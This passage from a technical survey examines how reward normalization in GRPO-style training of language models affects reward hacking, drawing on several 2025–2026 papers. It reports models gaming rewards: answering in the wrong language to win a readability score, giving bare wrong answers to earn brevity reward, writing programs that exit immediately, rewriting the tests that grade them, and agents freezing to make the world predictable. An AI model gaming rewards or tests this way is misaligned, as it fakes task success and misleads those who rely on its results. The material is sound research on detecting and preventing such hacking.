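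Dividing by the group's standard deviation is still unsafe with binary rewards if the policy can fool the checker. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* showed that the division caps the penalty for a hack that an audit catches. For noisy outcomes such as forecasts, the division discards the information in the size of a penalty.

Sun and colleagues point out that removing the division makes training sensitive to the scale of the reward. When *GDPO* (2026) removed it while training small models on two rewards at once, the share of correctly formatted answers fell to 0%. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation instead avoids this sensitivity and preserves differences between prompts. Khatri and colleagues, Mistral, and Liu and colleagues preferred this method, but for accuracy, stability or theoretical reasons rather than to reduce reward hacking. Its effect on reward hacking still needs a test that changes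 only the divisor and tracks both the proxy reward and an independent measure of quality.

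## Experiments with several reward terms

Developers often train a model on several rewards. A coding model may get one for passing tests, another for brevity and a third for correct formatting, and developers usually add them up before the update. Rescaling a single reward mainly changes its strength relative to the KL penalty. When several rewards are summed, their scales also determine which ones the policy learns to maximize, so normalization matters even without a KL penalty.

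### Two rewards in one sum

Suppose a policy writes four translations of a sentence. One reward measures accuracy, and each translation scores 1 point above or below the group's average. The other measures readability, and each translation scores 5 points above or below the average. The table shows the advantages when the code normalizes the sum of the rewards, as GRPO does, and when it normalizes each reward before adding them. In the columns marked 3:1, accuracy has three times the weight of readability.

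| Translation | Sum normalized, 1:1 | Sum normalized, 3:1 | Each normalized, 1:1 | Each normalized, 3:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, readable | 1.18 | 1.37 | 2 | 4 |
| Accurate, hard to read | −0.78 | −0.34 | 0 | 2 |
| Inaccurate, readable | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0 | −2 |
| Inaccurate, hard to read | −1.18 | −1.37 | −2 | −4 |

When the code normalizes the sum of the two rewards, the inaccurate but readable translation gets a positive advantage, and the accurate but hard-to-read one gets a negative advantage. Tripling the weight on accuracy doesn't reverse this, because readability varies five times as much and accuracy needs a weight above 5. Once both rewards are on a common scale, a weight of 3 is more than enough.

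The weight needed also changes from prompt to prompt. If all four translations are equally accurate, the weight on readability cancels out, just as a bonus weight does when every attempt fails. So using one weight for the whole run gives a different balance between accuracy and readability on each prompt.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that, for uncorrelated rewards and very large groups, a reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the summed reward. The reward with the largest standard deviation therefore influences the advantage most. In the example, the correlations are 0.20 for accuracy and 0.98 for readability. They are the same if the advantage isn't divided by the group's standard deviation, because dividing every sum in a group by the same number doesn't change their proportions. Normalizing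 each reward before summing makes both correlations 0.71.

### Translations in the wrong language

Ichihara and colleagues propose MO-GRPO, which computes a group-normalized advantage for each reward and adds up these advantages. They tested it by training three small language models to translate English into Japanese, and two of the three to translate English into Chinese. One reward was BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy, and the other was an automatic readability score.

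Text in the wrong language could score very well for readability. Llama-3.2-3B, trained with GRPO to write easily readable Japanese, answered one request with a simplified English sentence and got a readability score of 0.99. The table shows the same model's results on Chinese. GPT-4o-mini determined the win rates by comparing each policy's translations with those of the starting model.

| | Before training | GRPO | GRPO without division | MO-GRPO |
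|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Output not in Chinese | 14.7% | 68.7% | 70.7% | 5.6% |
| Win rate | 50% | 33.2% | 28.3% | 71.7% |
| Output not in Chinese, loophole closed | 14.7% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Win rate, loophole closed | 50% | 71.5% | 69.6% | 74.0% |

Removing the division did not help, as expected from the formula, but MO-GRPO helped by giving accuracy enough influence to counteract the faulty readability score. For the last two rows, Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for output that wasn't Chinese. This raised the win rates of the two GRPO versions almost to MO-GRPO's, so fixing the reward worked nearly as well as rebalancing its terms.

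Another experiment normalized each reward with a fixed mean and variance measured beforehand on older translation data. This also prevented the hacking and did only slightly worse than MO-GRPO. Putting the rewards on a common scale therefore seems to matter more than recomputing that scale for every group, although fixed statistics can become inaccurate when the kind of text changes.

Giving each reward equal influence isn't always useful. On general instructions, Ichihara and colleagues paired a reward model that favors long answers with a reward for staying close to a reference length. GRPO raised Qwen's reward model score from 5.55 to 5.81, while its length reward fell from 0.42 to 0.36. Under MO-GRPO, the scores ended at 5.51 and 0.44, close to their starting values. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome for conflicting goals, but it also means the policy learned very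 little.

### When one reward is easier to earn

*GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, also normalizes each reward within the group before adding them, then normalizes the total over the whole batch. It motivates this with an example of groups of two responses scored on two binary rewards. If one response earns neither reward, GRPO gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one or both. Normalizing the rewards separately raises the advantage for earning both to 1.41.

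The first experiment trained Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. Over five runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, separate normalization raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. GRPO without division by the standard deviation never learned the format. The correctness reward ranged over 6 points and the format reward over only 1. In groups where all the calls were equally good, the division would have scaled format differences up to the size that correctness differences had in other groups. This may be how GRPO learned the format, so enlarging a small but sound reward term can be useful.

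The mathematics experiments combined a reward for correct answers with a reward for keeping responses under 4,000 tokens. Keeping an answer short is easier than getting it right, and models trained with either GRPO or GDPO received nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps while correctness fell. Lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how often responses exceeded the limit.

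Paying the length reward only for correct answers worked better. The table gives results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME, a mathematics competition.

| Training | Accuracy | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Length reward for any answer, GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Length reward for any answer, GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Length reward for correct answers only, GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
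| Length reward for correct answers only, GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the combination of the conditional reward and separate normalization beat the original model's accuracy. Separate normalization alone reduced the loss without preventing it.

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, explain why putting rewards on a common scale may not be enough. Suppose a policy can work through a problem at length and be right 90% of the time, or give a short guess that is always wrong but always earns the brevity reward. Working through the problem earns 0.9 on average, and guessing earns 1. For an idealized version of GRPO, they prove that if a rule treats two rewards alike and gives credit for earning either one, training ends with the policy pursuing whichever is easier to earn, wherever it started. In their simulation, training with MO-GRPO ended the same way.

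A Qwen3 model trained on the sum of correctness and brevity behaved in much the same way. When asked for the remainder of $46^{925}$ divided by 21, it replied with only a boxed "1", which took eight tokens. The correct answer is 4. Other models learned to write programs that exited immediately, which earned a reward for speed.

In the 90% example, a brevity weight below 0.9 would favor working through the problem. But if the policy solves only 20% of its problems, the weight has to be below 0.2. This may be why Li and colleagues found that a weight that was safe for one model size failed at another, and that lower weights generally delayed the collapse without preventing it.

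Their solution gives the extra reward only when the main one is satisfied, like the conditional length reward in GDPO. Qwen3-4B trained this way with a brevity reward solved 58.1% of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 22.0% when trained on the plain sum. Its responses were still 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. To choose the main reward automatically, they train briefly on each reward alone and pick the one that changes the policy least. This chose correctness in every setting they tested, but it could presumably choose the wrong reward if that reward can be exploited with only a small change in behavior.

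### Rubric scores for correct answers

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, combined a check of the final answer with a rubric score for the reasoning. A language model scored each solution 0, 0.5 or 1. The rubric was meant to provide a signal when the responses in a group are all correct or all wrong, since right-or-wrong rewards provide none in those cases. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of responses with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% during training.

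With training on the rubric score alone, accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, first rose to 44.0%. It then collapsed as responses grew longer, including a drop from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the rubric score approached its maximum. Responses eventually reached about 6,500 tokens. On one problem about divisibility, three sampled answers all began sensibly but ended with a neat solution to the same unrelated exercise about perpendicular vectors.

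Multiplying the rubric score by the correctness reward removed the incentive to write polished wrong answers, but accuracy peaked at 46.7%, barely above the 46.3% reached with the correctness reward alone. PAPO instead normalizes correctness over the whole group and the rubric score over the correct answers only, then adds the two resulting advantages. The table compares this with multiplication for a group of four answers.

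| Answer | Product of rewards, normalized | PAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, rubric score 1 | 1.51 | 2 |
| Correct, rubric score 0.5 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Wrong | −0.90 | −1 |
| Wrong | −0.90 | −1 |

Under PAPO, a flawed solution with the right answer gets no reinforcement in this group, and it can get a negative advantage in others. PAPO reached 51.3%, while normalizing the rubric score over the whole group, with wrong answers counted as 0, reached 49.6%.

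When every answer in a group is correct, the product of the rewards is the rubric score, and normalizing it gives exactly PAPO's advantages. Such groups therefore can't explain why PAPO outperforms multiplication, though Tan and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to them. The difference must come from mixed groups, where the gap between right and wrong answers obscures the rubric's finer distinctions if the code normalizes the two together.

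The same paper replaced the rubric with cruder signals while leaving the rest of training unchanged. These are OlympiadBench results from single matched runs.

| Signal added to correctness | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 43.0% |
| Rubric, correct answers only | 50.0% | 49.7% |
| Length, correct answers only | 47.0% | 40.5% |
| Length, all answers | 43.1% | 1.7% |
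| Random three-level score, correct answers only | 42.4% | 37.4% |

Restricting the length signal to correct answers prevented the collapse, because long wrong answers no longer earned extra reward. The model was still slightly worse than one trained on correctness alone, so PAPO's gains also depended on the rubric being informative. On a sample of correct answers, the rubric's judgments matched the majority of three human annotators 94.6% of the time.

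### Agents rewarded for making correct predictions

The most detailed study of a small bonus under group normalization is *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, which Wang published in July 2026. It covers 74 training runs, with predictions that Wang registered before the results came in. Most runs used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as finding an object and putting it somewhere. The agent had up to 50 steps per task and earned 10 points for success and 0 for failure. The agents were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

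The bonus for predicting the next observation covered a few features, such as the agent's location and whether any objects would be visible. A program scored each prediction between 0 and 1, and changes in this score had a weight of 0.1 in the reward. The bonus is meant to give an agent that rarely succeeds something to learn from.

If the prediction score alternates between 0.5 and 1, the agent receives +0.05, −0.05, +0.05 and so on, and the total never exceeds 0.05. But Wang's program normalized the reward at each step, not the total. If these were the only rewards in the group, they would become advantages of about +1 and −1, as large as those for succeeding or failing at a task. Fu and colleagues recommend bounded rewards as a protection against hacking, but Wang argues that a bound on the total no longer holds after normalization at each step.

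The table gives success rates for the 4-billion-parameter agent, averaged over the last six checks during training.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO, no bonus | 49.5% |
| GRPO, bonus weight 0.1 | 1.0% |
| GRPO, bonus weight 0.03 | 0.0% |
| GRPO, bonus weight 0.01 | 1.0% |
| Bonus weight 0.1, no division by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| No bonus, no division | 52.6% |
| Bonus weight 0.1, groups in which every attempt failed left out | 39.6% |

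Cutting the bonus's weight tenfold made no difference, but removing only the division restored the success rate to the baseline. All eleven runs that kept the bonus with ordinary group normalization collapsed, across three model sizes and groups of 4, 8 and 16 attempts. Even without the division, the bonus brought no lasting improvement over training with no bonus.

The collapsed agents had learned to make the world predictable by moving little and repeating their actions. In a replay, a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time. It also made fewer invalid moves, so it looked better on simple measures of compliance than the healthy agent, which could do the tasks. The paper's title refers to the old puzzle of why a creature that dislikes surprise doesn't just sit in a dark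 room.

The collapse reinforced itself. As the agent succeeded less often, more groups contained only failed attempts, and in those groups the bonus alone determined which attempts were reinforced. Wang tried removing the division 70 steps after one agent's success rate first hit zero, but the agent never recovered. Gradually withdrawing the bonus worked only when Wang did it before performance had started to fall.

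WebShop, a simulated online store, gave similar results. With a small catalog, the bonus reduced success from 60.4% to 1.0%, and removing the division brought it back to 59.4%. With a catalog of over a million products, the bonus reduced success from 29.2% to 0.5%.

Wang also tested the ALFWorld bonus with other algorithms. PPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++ did not collapse, even though REINFORCE++ divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. A variant of GRPO did collapse. It forms groups at individual steps but still divides by each group's standard deviation. This suggests that dividing within groups causes the collapse, rather than normalization in general.

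### Predicting which bonuses are dangerous

Wang proposes judging a bonus by how much and for how long it varies within a group, rather than by its size. Under this *variance criterion*, a bonus is dangerous if it keeps varying while it accounts for most of the differences in reward. A bonus that soon becomes the same for every attempt should be fairly safe, because the division then has no differences in the bonus to enlarge.

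The criterion accounts for every collapse caused by a bonus in the study, but its predictions were mixed. Wang expected a bonus for improvements in prediction accuracy to be safe, because it should stop varying once the agent had mastered prediction. Instead, accuracy levelled off at 0.92 and kept fluctuating, and success ended at 28.1%. Wang then revised the criterion to cover variance throughout training instead of only at the end, so this case isn't an independent test of the revised version. The revised criterion also wrongly classed a bonus for recalling past observations as unsafe. In a larger test, success with that bonus stayed at the baseline.

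Random bonuses with the same variance lowered success to 23.4% but never to zero, so a total collapse apparently also required a bonus that the agent could learn to control.

Wang's early-warning rule raises an alarm when the agent's choices have become less varied, its predictions are at least 95% accurate, and its episodes last at least 95% of the maximum length. Wang set the thresholds using four collapsed runs and applied the rule to fourteen others. It raised an alarm 73, 53 and 13 steps before the three collapses among them, and also in one of the eleven runs that looked healthy. Wang did not test the rule on later collapses, and the rule would miss agents that fail in other ways, such as by writing ever shorter responses.

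The study has one author and uses one family of models, one agent program and essentially one type of bonus. Most variants ran with a single random seed, and each check during training used only 32 episodes, so differences of several points are weak evidence. The fall from about 50% to zero is far too large for noise to explain, and the algebra behind it doesn't depend on the model. It is much less certain how common such collapses are with other bonuses.

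### Small discounts and penalties

A length discount can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. *Learning When to Think* (2026) considers a reward that shrinks slightly with every token of reasoning. With a factor of 0.99999 per token, a correct answer earns 0.99 after 1,000 tokens and 0.97 after 3,000. If a group contains two correct answers of each length, dividing by the standard deviation turns this difference of 0.02 into advantages of +1 and −1. A group with two right and two wrong answers gets about the same advantages, so saving 2,000 tokens counts about as much as solving a problem. For this reason, the paper only subtracts the mean.

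A penalty for cheating can come before or after normalization. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studies models that learn to rewrite the tests that grade them. It uses a model's internal activity to estimate how much each response resembles cheating, and penalizes responses with above-average estimates. The paper argues that the penalty must come before group normalization, or normalization will undo it.

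Subtracting a penalty for cheating before normalization discourages cheating only in some groups. Suppose a response earns 1 point for passing the tests and loses 0.1 for cheating. In a group with one honest pass and three cheats that pass, the advantages are 1.73 for the honest response and −0.58 for each cheat. In a group with two cheats that pass and two honest failures, the rewards are 0.9, 0.9, 0 and 0. Normalization then undoes the penalty, giving each cheat an advantage of +1 and each failure −1, the same as without a penalty. This is the harder case, because a model that can't solve a problem honestly produces many such groups. A penalty larger than the reward for passing would reverse the signs, so that the cheats got the negative advantages.

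### Separate normalization of an unreliable reward

Normalizing each reward separately gives every term a fixed influence, even if it is meaningless. Suppose a reliable reward has a standard deviation of 1 and a meaningless one has a standard deviation of 0.1. The meaningless reward accounts for about 1% of the variance in a plain sum, but half of it after separate normalization with equal weights.

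The noise amplification that Wang and colleagues describe for single rewards in *RAGEN-2* then applies to each term, and a larger, more reliable term can no longer outweigh a noisy one.

In the PAPO experiments, the random scores lowered final accuracy from 43.0% to 37.4%, even with their influence restricted to correct answers.

Wang trained agents with a prediction bonus that the policy could exploit. One variant normalized the bonus separately and then multiplied it by 0.1, so that normalization could not cancel the weight. These agents did not collapse, but their success rates in the final evaluation of 140 games were 27.9% and 32.1% across two random seeds, compared with 42.9% and 40.7% for the matching runs without a bonus. The bonus contributed less to the advantage than in the harmless run without division. Wang attributes the lower success rates to separate normalization, which keeps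 the pressure from the bonus at a fixed size even as the real differences in the bonus shrink, whereas without division the pressure shrinks with them.

MO-GRPO's success with translation is compatible with this, because the exploitable reward there had the larger spread and normalization reduced its influence. In Wang's experiments, the exploitable reward was small, and normalization increased it. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are a problem when reward models differ in reliability. They suggest weighting each normalized reward by how much the developer trusts it, but did not test this.
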